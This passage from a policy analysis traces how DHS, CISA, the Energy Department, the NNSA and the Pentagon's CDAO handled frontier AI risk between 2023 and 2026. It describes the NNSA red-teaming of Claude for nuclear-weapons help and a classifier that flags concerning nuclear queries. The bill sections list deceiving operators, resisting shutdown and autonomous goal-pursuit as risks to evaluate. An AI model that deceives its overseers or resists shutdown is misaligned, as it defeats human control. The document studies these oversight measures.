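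The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to put them into practice through existing coordination groups and work "led by the White House". It would also include AI in its own threat assessments, planning and purchasing. Biden had invited the department to recommend regulation, but there is no public sign that the office used the invitation to ask for legal powers or for money to test models itself.

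Four months after the report became public, Biden issued NSM-25, which gave Homeland Security only a supporting role in CBRN testing. The office may have sought the work and lost, or may never have wanted it. Either way, its past management problems would have made it a risky choice, and the Energy Department's national laboratories had far more scientists who could do the testing.

### CISA's view of AI as software

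CISA published a plan for its AI work in November 2023, within weeks of Biden's order. The plan combined tasks from the order with others CISA had added, but almost all were close to its existing work. CISA (2023) argued that AI systems are software, so "fundamental security practices still apply". Earlier in 2023 it had begun urging manufacturers to make their products "secure by design" instead of leaving customers to deal with the flaws, and it now asked the same of AI developers.

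Under the five-part plan, CISA would use AI in its own work, help other organisations adopt AI securely, protect infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperate with other agencies and countries, and hire and train staff. The specific tasks included testing whether its usual process for reporting and fixing software flaws worked for a flaw in an AI system, writing guidance on red-teaming AI, and setting up a group called JCDC.AI to bring AI companies together with infrastructure operators.

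A secure AI system is not necessarily a safe one. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing a model, corrupting its training data or taking control of it. A model protected in all these ways could still explain to an ordinary customer how to attack a power company. CISA's plan covered this danger under malicious use, but in vaguer terms than it used for security. It proposed to measure progress by counting publications and meetings, which would measure the agency's activity but not whether infrastructure had become harder to attack.

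In April 2024 CISA led the writing of the department's AI guidelines for infrastructure owners. The guidelines introduced the three kinds of threat that the board's framework later used, and built on NIST's method for managing AI risk. On Biden's orders, CISA also completed a trial of AI tools for finding flaws in government software. Later that year its staff worked directly with a frontier model when they helped the Institute test the cyber abilities of OpenAI's o1.

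### Seventeen incomplete risk assessments

Biden's order also required federal agencies to work with CISA to assess how AI might endanger each kind of infrastructure. Nine agencies share responsibility for the 16 official sectors, which include energy, water and financial services. They had to send DHS their first assessments by 29 January 2024.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined all 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. The auditors looked for six things: a written method, the uses of AI in the sector, the possible risks, the level of each risk, ways to reduce the risks, and an explanation of which measure addressed which risk. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none fully covered all six points. None properly evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do.

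The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

Expected yearly loss = chance of the event in a year × damage if it happens

An agency cannot tell which of two problems deserves more money if it knows only how much damage each could cause. Suppose faulty AI software at a utility has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $2 million of damage, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. An attack planned with the help of a frontier model might cause $1 billion of damage. If the chance of that attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $10,000.

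Frontier risks are especially hard to assess this way because there are few past attacks from which to estimate the likelihood of another. But the auditors mostly blamed the agencies' 90-day deadline and DHS's instructions, which did not ask for everything a sound assessment needs. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed with the criticism, and CISA planned another update that November.

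The update had not satisfied GAO by February 2026, when the auditors still listed their recommendation as open. DHS attributed the delay to a March 2025 order by Trump, which led officials to pause Biden's critical infrastructure policy while they reviewed it. It expected to finish the update by 31 March 2027, more than two years after the audit. The revocation of EO 14110 had also ended the requirement for yearly assessments, days before the second round was due.

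### How the board ended

The board lost its members on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, when the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees. He explained in a memo that the department was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and focusing on national security, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

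The board still formally existed. On 29 January Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, asked the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the advisers or appoint qualified replacements. He attached a list of 35 active committees that included the AI board, with EO 14110 as the board's legal basis. Trump had revoked that order nine days earlier, but Mayorkas had also relied on the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary create advisory committees. Noem could therefore have kept the board.

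She abolished it effective 7 March, along with seven other bodies. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) says that ending them was in the department's best interest and cites a February order from Trump on reducing the federal bureaucracy. It gives no reason specific to AI. The notice also relies partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, even though Mayorkas had exempted the board from it. This suggests that officials handled the eight bodies as a batch.

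The removals look much more like a general sweep than a judgement on AI policy. Huffman's memo removed advisers on fishing safety and Great Lakes shipping along with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had served on DHS committees under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, thought the motive was political. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he predicted that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. He recalled that earlier officials had asked members about their politics only to show that a committee was balanced. His experience shows how unusual the removals were, but not why Huffman ordered them.

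AI policy may still have made the board easier to abolish. Peters's list traces four committees to presidential authority, and of these only the AI board appears in the March notice. The revocation of Biden's order had ended the department's duty to keep the board. Noem also had several weeks to appoint her own AI advisers and did not. This suggests she saw little use for the board, though it does not show that she objected to its work.

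Closing the board ended regular meetings between the people who ran AI companies and some of those who ran infrastructure, but the government lost no legal power and companies could still follow the framework. The office for countering weapons of mass destruction had also suggested using the board to share information about CBRN risks. It is hard to judge how useful the board was, because it lost its members after less than nine months and had met mostly in private.

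Other closures probably did more damage than the AI board's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members on the same day, had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A former member told Axios that any new members would probably have to start again (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). The March notice also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies and agencies a protected way to discuss threats. That council was probably more useful than the AI board to a water company worried about AI-assisted attacks.

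### More responsibility for a smaller CISA

CISA's formal role in frontier AI grew in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 made it responsible, along with the NSA and the Treasury Department, for setting up classified tests of frontier models' cyber abilities. Under Biden, CISA had lent experts to other agencies' tests, but NSM-25 had not put it in charge of any.

By the time CISA took on the new role, the administration had shrunk the agency's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that often criticises the administration, described CISA as "in tatters" and noted that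 Trump's order did not explain how the agency would find the staff or money for the tests.

CISA's new responsibility is therefore weak evidence that the agency wanted to judge frontier models. If its leaders had sought the work in the way Niskanen expected, they would probably have requested more money, but the published budget proposed a large cut. CISA may still have asked the White House for more in private. Ting's warning that a reluctant agency can end up with more work also applies here.

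The agency was still doing its older work in October 2026, when it gave federal agencies days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, according to a Federal News Network headline. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary Federal News Network published at the end of October, called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise.

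## The Energy Department's bids for a central role

Unlike Homeland Security, the Energy Department already had the scientists and computers to test a frontier model itself. In 2024 it proposed an AI programme that one of its architects thought would need about 2,000 more staff, and two senators tried to give it $2.4 billion a year. The department mainly wanted AI to speed up science. Of the dangers posed by frontier AI, it pushed hardest for a central role in those involving nuclear weapons.

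The department grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 researchers. In 2024 they ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), an agreement with the Commerce Department. The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons and holds secret data on how they work. It relies heavily on simulation to maintain the weapons, which is one reason the department needed very powerful computers long before companies began training large language models.

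On Halperin's theory, the department's essence is its older work in large-scale science, supercomputing and nuclear weapons. We would therefore expect it to welcome AI as a research tool and to insist on handling anything that touched weapons secrets, but not to fight for responsibility for AI systems that escape human control.

### FASST and its science models

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced the programme in May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. Its name was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The programme had four parts:

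- **Data:** put the laboratories' scientific results into a form that models can learn from.
- **Computing:** build new AI supercomputers that use less energy.
- **Models:** develop "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI models and systems.
- **Applications:** use AI in science, energy and national security.

Rick Stevens, who ran the computing directorate at Argonne National Laboratory and had helped design FASST, gave the fullest public account of the plan in a presentation to one of the department's advisory committees. According to the American Institute of Physics report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction*, he gave 11 examples of models the department might build, on subjects from particle physics to the electric grid. Each would need around 100 people to develop and evaluate it. Building them could "completely consume" the two largest computers run by the department's Office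 of Science, so the department would probably have to buy more. He imagined about 200,000 researchers using the finished models every day.

Most of these models were not frontier models. Helena Fu, who directed the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said FASST was less about the models behind chatbots than about models that had learned "the language of biology or chemistry or physics", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Stevens argued that the department had to build these models because companies had told the department they could not afford to.

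The department requested $455 million for all its AI work in 2025. AIP calculates that this was 53 percent more than it spent in 2023, which implies that it spent nearly $300 million that year. Divyansh Kaushik, by then at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Even $20 billion would come to $4 billion a year, almost nine times the 2025 request.

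A former congressional staffer told Axios that the national laboratories had discussed funding on that scale in a briefing in 2023. The laboratories were therefore promoting a large AI programme well before Turk announced one, and possibly before Biden signed EO 14110 that October. Stevens said the department had everything it needed for AI but "didn't have" a mandate until recently. The order gave it one, but no money. The pursuit of new funding is close to the behaviour Niskanen expected, though the enthusiasm may have been stronger in the laboratories than at headquarters. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, and much of the new money would have gone to them.

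Safety was a small part of the pitch. In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy published a notice asking the public 16 questions about FASST. In one, it asked what should inform its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", particularly for CBRN risks. In another, it asked how to weigh the benefits of releasing scientific models openly against the security concerns. The others covered subjects such as which data to prepare first, how to allocate supercomputer time, and how to train staff.

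The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged the department in its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) to test for both misuse and "technical risks", meaning harm that a model causes without any malicious user. It also suggested working with the Institute and METR. The department's question had named only CBRN risks, so a group worried about loss of control had reason to ask for broader testing.

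FASST's promoters also used safety to argue for American leadership and for the department to build more AI. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, quotes the department's warning in a fact sheet that without quick government leadership the nation "risks falling behind in the development of safe and trustworthy AI".

### The senators' $12 billion bill

On 10 July 2024, six days before the department published its plan for FASST, Joe Manchin and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to create the programme in law. Manchin chaired the Senate committee that oversees the department. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The laboratories would have hosted at least eight AI research centres, each with at least $30 million a year, and the department would have had to hire and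 train at least 500 new researchers.

The bill defined frontier AI as "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and any model with more than a trillion parameters. This is a scientist's definition, based on what nobody has built yet. A separate definition of "foundation model", which Manchin and Murkowski took largely from Biden's order, covered only models with dangerous abilities. The bill also directed the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. Read literally, this required the department to build dangerous models, which was surely a drafting mistake.

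The bill went much further on risk than FASST's own publicity did. The energy secretary would have had to run a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with Commerce, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The programme had to cover at least these abilities:

- producing classified information, including about nuclear weapons
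- helping to create CBRN threats, or threats to infrastructure
- helping to write malware that endangers national security
- undermining public trust in AI or national security
- deceiving the people or computer systems in charge of it
- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

The last two concern loss of control, which is far from the department's older work. The bill would have given the department a statutory claim to almost every kind of frontier risk. But it gave the department no power to make a company submit a model or delay its release, and it did not reserve a specific share of the money for the risk programme. Evaluating AI was one of the bill's many tasks, along with new computers, training data, faster environmental permits and a study of power for data centres.

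The documents from a U.S. Senate hearing that Manchin chaired include a letter supporting a "FASST Act", signed by AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five design or make chips or computers, so they had an interest in a programme that would have required the government to buy a lot of both.

Manchin's committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. The new version kept the list of risks and added two, but dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the guaranteed funding for the research centres. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

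### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

While the laboratories were asking for supercomputers, a small part of the NNSA had begun testing a commercial model. From April 2024, its experts red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. They did so in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for government use. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

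The tests began six months before NSM-25 gave Energy the lead on nuclear testing, but the department had not taken them on entirely by choice. Biden's 2023 order had already directed it to build tools for detecting nuclear and other threats in a model's output, and Axios reported that the red-teaming was part of carrying out that order. The NNSA still seems to have wanted the work. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", a claim that fits Carpenter's account of reputation.

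Smith's claim was also true. If a model gives a detailed answer about the design of a weapon, a tester who knows only the public literature can't tell whether the secret parts are right, and a wrong answer might be harmless. The NNSA's weapons experts could tell, but they couldn't publish what they found, and Anthropic did not disclose the results either. Outsiders therefore don't know whether or how often Claude gave dangerous help, or whether newer versions did better or worse.

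### A filter for nuclear weapons queries

The NNSA and Anthropic then tried to turn the testers' findings into a safeguard. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, AI software that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It should flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how a reactor works.

The difficulty was that the NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. As Anthropic describes it, they got round this in several steps:

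1. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share with the company.
2. Anthropic's staff built a classifier from the list.
3. They generated artificial test prompts, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly.
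5. Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts in the test. If *h* is the share that were concerning, then:

Overall accuracy = 0.948*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

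This gives *h* ≈ 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A perfect score on 80 prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving it (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A small error rate matters much more in real use, where hardly anyone is trying to build a bomb. If 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be a real attempt.

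Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so it is hard to say how well the classifier works outside the test.

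Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is fair if the concern is that Claude might leak a secret design, but weaker if the concern is that a model could help someone find and combine public information or avoid mistakes. A classifier could also alert Anthropic to a user with bad intentions even if Claude's answers were useless. The NNSA's test results would help show how much danger there was to begin with, but they are secret.

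Testing and building the classifier required no new authority over companies, and there is no public evidence that the NNSA sought any. Anthropic offered to share the method with other developers, who were not required to use it.

### The agreement with Commerce

In the summer of 2024 the Energy Department and NIST agreed on how to share the testing of AI models. Officials signed the agreement between 22 July and 22 August, at least two months before Biden issued NSM-25. The division of work in the U.S. Department of Energy agreement closely resembles the one that Biden later ordered:

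| Task | Energy | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Leads both classified and unclassified tests | Learns classified conclusions if staff have clearance and need to know |
| Chemical and biological tests | Carries out both kinds | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyberattack, autonomy and loss-of-control tests | No specific role | Leads unclassified tests |
| Access to companies' models | Uses the access that Commerce negotiates | Leads negotiations for both departments |
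| Computing | Tries to provide time on supercomputers and secure cloud systems | Can request it |

The agreement is the closest thing to a public record of what the two departments wanted from NSM-25. It shows that they had accepted the main boundary between them before the president made it official. White House staff may have suggested the boundary, since a draft of the memorandum was due on 26 July, four days after the first signature. Either way, nobody imposed it to settle an open fight between the departments over the work.

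The agreement is also good evidence of what Energy's leaders cared about most. One of the department's under secretaries signed it twelve days after Manchin and Murkowski introduced a bill that would have had the department evaluate deception and autonomous behaviour. As Halperin would have predicted, the agreement left loss of control to Commerce but kept Energy in the lead on nuclear risk, even for unclassified tests, where secrecy was less of a reason to exclude the Institute.

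The agreement committed the departments to little. It was not legally binding, provided no money, and would last five years unless either side left with 30 days' notice. But the departments were careful about credit. Commerce promised to describe Energy publicly as a partner of the Institute, and Energy promised to do the same for Commerce.

The Energy and Commerce departments had planned to announce their agreement within 30 days of signing it but waited until 30 October 2024, six days after the national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25). In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the science of AI safety. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm began by calling AI "the next frontier for scientific and clean energy breakthroughs". In November, the Energy Department joined the AI Safety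 Institute's testing task force.

### Why FASST went unfunded

Senate appropriators favored FASST, and Congress never voted it down. In the summer of 2024, the appropriators recommended a new $100 million budget line for AI, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2024). They also wanted the Office of Science to spend at least $160 million on AI. These sums were much larger than the Institute's $10 million but far below what Manchin and Murkowski proposed.

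The Senate and House then failed to agree on a normal budget, so in March 2025 Congress passed a single law that funded most of the government until September, largely at 2024 levels (GovWin IQ, *Congress Passes FY 2025 Appropriations*, 2025). Holt (2025), an energy specialist at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the law left out the projects members had requested for their own districts, which reduced some of the Energy Department's funding. Because Congress mostly repeated the previous budget, it was harder to get funding for a programme that was still mainly a proposal.

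FASST had also lost its sponsors in January 2025, when Manchin retired and Biden's appointees left the department. In its last weeks under Biden, the department was still calling FASST a "proposed initiative". It had reopened its request for public comments, citing "overwhelming public interest", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). The new deadline was 17 February, four weeks after Trump took office.

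Congress did fund part of the scientific programme a few months later. The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave the department $150 million for an "American science cloud" that would let researchers use AI computing (Almeida, 2026, *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push*).

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. He put the energy secretary, Chris Wright, in charge of carrying it out, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. Wright chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, to run it. The department said it aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

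Genesis has a new name and a Republican sponsor, but most of it would have been familiar to Stevens. Comparing the order, The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), with the four parts of FASST shows how much survived:

| FASST, 2024 | Closest match in Genesis, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data ready for AI | Secure access to federal, private and artificially generated scientific data |
| New AI supercomputers | One platform linking the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud systems |
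| Safe and trustworthy models | Scientific models, with rules on cybersecurity and on who may use them |
| Applications in science, energy and security | At least 20 national challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology |

Genesis also went further than FASST in some respects. Trump wanted AI agents to test hypotheses and run parts of the research themselves, and he asked Wright to review which laboratories could let AI direct robotic experiments. Wright had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Like Biden, Trump made the work depend on money that Congress had not yet approved.

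Interest in judging other people's models disappeared. Trump's order protects the government's data from theft and misuse, but it doesn't require the department to test commercial AI for dangerous abilities. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's new head, didn't mention such tests either in his launch statement, published in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). He said that the NNSA would use AI to strengthen the country's nuclear deterrent.

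But the department didn't abandon the testing. In late 2026 its main AI page was *What is Super Intelligence?*, at the web address it had once used for FASST. Most of the page is about scientific research and electricity for data centres. A short section near the end describes the department as "leading the way" in adversarial tests for CBRN threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid.

Moe's theory explains the loss of the risk work fairly well, because that work faded when a president with different priorities took office. It explains the science programme less well. The laboratories were asking for the programme in 2023, Biden's appointees adopted it in 2024, and Trump's appointees launched a very similar one in 2025. It seems much more likely that the laboratories kept offering the idea to whoever was in power than that both administrations had it independently.

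### Compulsory evaluation by a department that hadn't asked for it

Two months before Genesis, two senators had proposed a very different role for the department. On 29 September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI, which it defines as any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce's abandoned reporting rule had used the same threshold.

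Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over a model's code, weights and training data. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests by skilled red teams and give each developer a report on the results. After 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

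The bill treats loss of control as a central concern, including AI that deceives its operators, resists being shut down or pursues goals its designers didn't intend. Under the bill, the department would also consider whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, and propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Some of the definitions are too broad to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario", for example, includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which ordinary chatbots regularly do.

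Even with the fines, the department's power would also be limited. A company would have to take part and provide information before releasing a model, but the bill doesn't require the model to pass any tests. If testing showed that the model could help build a weapon, the department could warn the developer and tell Congress, but it could not ban the release for that reason alone.

In the statements published in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain why they chose the Energy Department. They most likely chose it because they wanted classified tests, and it had the facilities and some experience. Commerce was also an unpromising place for compulsory testing after Lutnick's changes to the Institute that June.

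There is no sign that the department sought this role, and it had good reasons not to. The bill provides no money for the programme, would bring the department into conflict with powerful companies, and goes against the president's policy of removing barriers to AI. Niskanen's and Wilson's theories both predict that an agency will avoid an unfunded and contested job. The bill is therefore best seen as an attempt by Congress to assign the role to the department, which is the kind of case that interested Moe.

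The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee on the day senators introduced it. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, records no action since.

### Should Energy be responsible for frontier risk?

The best argument for giving the Energy Department a central role is that no other agency can properly test AI models for nuclear risks. The department has the classified data, experts who understand it, and computers on which they can safely examine a model. Its laboratories also employ chemists and biologists, so it could extend the same approach to chemical and biological weapons. After decades of looking after nuclear warheads, the department should also be used to dealing with the risk of very unlikely but very serious accidents.

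The department's supercomputers are a less convincing argument for giving it a central role, because testing a frontier model takes far less computing power than training one. Evaluators might also have had to compete for time on the Office of Science's two largest machines, since Stevens expected his science models to use up their capacity.

The department's interest in building AI creates a conflict of interest. It now depends on AI companies as partners in Genesis, and OpenAI has signed an agreement to support the mission with its models, according to AiNews. An official who needs a company's help to meet a presidential deadline may hesitate to report that its latest model is dangerous. A similar conflict arose at one of the department's predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split those jobs in 1974, largely because critics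 thought the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation, and the promotional work eventually passed to the Energy Department.

Concentrating models in the laboratories would also make them a target. Kaushik warned Axios that keeping models trained on classified data in one department could give adversaries "a single point of attack". Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would add to the danger by letting the department collect companies' weights. In 2023 the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, access to their premises, information or technology, according to the amended version of Manchin and Murkowski's Senate bill, to which the committee had added rules on screening such visitors. A developer would reasonably want to know who could get near its weights, though most of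 these visitors were presumably there for open research and access to a laboratory doesn't mean access to its secrets.

The department has no comparable advantage in assessing loss of control. Access to nuclear secrets doesn't help in judging whether a model is deceiving its operators, and by 2024 the Institute already had a specialist, Christiano. The division of work in the 2024 agreement therefore suited both departments and made sense on the merits.

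The lawmakers who considered moving CAISI to Energy in 2026 were worried about Commerce's conflict of interest. After Genesis, Energy had a similar one.

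## The Defense Department's AI office

Like the Energy Department, the Defense Department wanted frontier AI mainly for its own work. It checked models for faults that could harm its operations, but there is no public sign that its central AI office sought the job of judging how dangerous a model might be if other people used it.

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021 to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The center's job had been to "develop, mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In February 2022 the department told CDAO to lead its strategy on data and AI, remove obstacles to adoption, build infrastructure and spread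 proven tools. These instructions predate ChatGPT, so they are a fair guide to what Halperin would call the office's essence, which was getting AI into use.

CDAO started in a strong position. It reported directly to the deputy secretary, who runs the department day to day. It also had powers over policy, research and purchasing that the department normally divides among three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025).

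CDAO served only customers inside the department, including the defence secretary's own office, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run military operations. Every quarter it let the commands try new AI tools in experiments, and the most successful tools went straight into use. It also ran two widely used data systems, Advana and the Maven Smart System. The NSA, another part of the department, was responsible for testing models' ability to assist cyberattacks.

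### Task Force Lima

Hicks set up Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, eleven weeks before Biden signed EO 14110. The department acted before any president told it to, but it claimed responsibility for using generative AI, not for the risks of frontier models. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), Hicks acknowledged "significant new risks" and wrote that the department faced "an imperative to explore the use of this technology". She wanted the task force to speed up promising projects, connect separate teams, and evaluate what the department would have to change, from training to policy. She also wanted it to teach responsible use and coordinate with other agencies, allies and companies.

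CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the task force, and a Navy captain, M. Xavier Lugo, led it. CDAO invited people across the department and the rest of the federal government to propose uses. Over a year, Lugo's team studied hundreds of tasks that AI might do faster or better and sorted them into 15 areas, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists:

- **Warfighting (eight areas):** command and control, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, intelligence, information operations, and cyber operations.
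- **Management (seven areas):** finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal analysis, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

This list includes cyber operations because the military might want a model's help with them. The AI Safety Institute tested models for the same skill out of concern that attackers could use it.

The department has published only a short summary of the task force's final report. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists four technical problems that limit where the military can use generative AI: false statements that a model presents as fact, answers that nobody can explain, security flaws, and weak methods of testing. It also warns that staff might leak secret material by pasting it into a commercial chatbot, and that a model might combine many harmless facts into something that ought to be classified. It advises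 using generative AI only where the technology is well suited to the task, and making sure users understand its limits first.

Task Force Lima's summary covers three kinds of mistake. For example, if an analyst asked a model to summarise 200 intelligence reports, the model could invent a troop movement, the analyst could use a commercial chatbot that isn't cleared for secrets, or a commander could act on the model's summary without checking it. The task force's summary doesn't mention dangers like a model teaching a stranger how to grow a dangerous virus, which it might be able to do even if it summarised the reports perfectly. It also doesn't mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. The full report may say more.

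CDAO cited NSM-25 in the summary, but only for the president's instructions to use advanced AI with safeguards. It ended by recommending eight ongoing tasks, such as running experiments, writing a purchasing strategy and following new testing techniques, and proposed itself as the lead office for all of them. CDAO was clearly seeking more responsibility, but only for the department's own use of AI.

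### A hundred million dollars for pilots

The task force was due to run for 18 months but finished its analysis in 12. In December 2024 CDAO's head, Radha Plumb, closed it and launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations, in partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies. She had $100 million for the first projects, divided as follows in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments*:

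| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to small and non-traditional companies working on generative AI | $40 million |
| Four pilot projects with frontier models, two for military operations and two for office work | $35 million |
| Computing power and four "sandboxes", isolated systems for trying out AI tools | $20 million |
| More generative AI in the quarterly experiments with combatant commands | $5 million |

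The total was ten times the maximum Congress let NIST spend on setting up the Institute in 2024. None of the four items was specifically for finding out whether models had dangerous abilities. Much of the money would go outside the department, including the $40 million for small companies, so the programme is weaker evidence of budget-seeking than its size suggests.

The cell would look for promising tools, test them quickly, decide whether they were useful and could work on a large scale, and buy them for wider use. Its pilots would run in 90-day periods, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. Plumb spoke of "significant national security risks" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea adopting AI faster.

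### How the department checks the AI it uses

It would be unfair to conclude that the department ignored safety. A commercial model has to pass several checks before soldiers can rely on it:

1. **The company.** Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the department's security agency cleared it to support top secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
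2. **The network.** Software needs an "authority to operate", which is formal permission to run on military systems. CDAO kept a dashboard showing which language models had it. Task Force Lima also wanted to make the process faster.
3. **The task.** Users try the model in a sandbox or pilot project. The task force recommended placing professional testers in the pilot teams.
4. **The weapon.** Autonomous weapons need a further review under the department's Directive 3000.09.

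Plumb described the third check most fully. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, she said responsible AI is essentially about whether models do what the department wants and avoid what it doesn't. The department already applied this standard to weapons and other hardware. CDAO had written a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for generative models. Plumb expected the reliability required to vary with the task.

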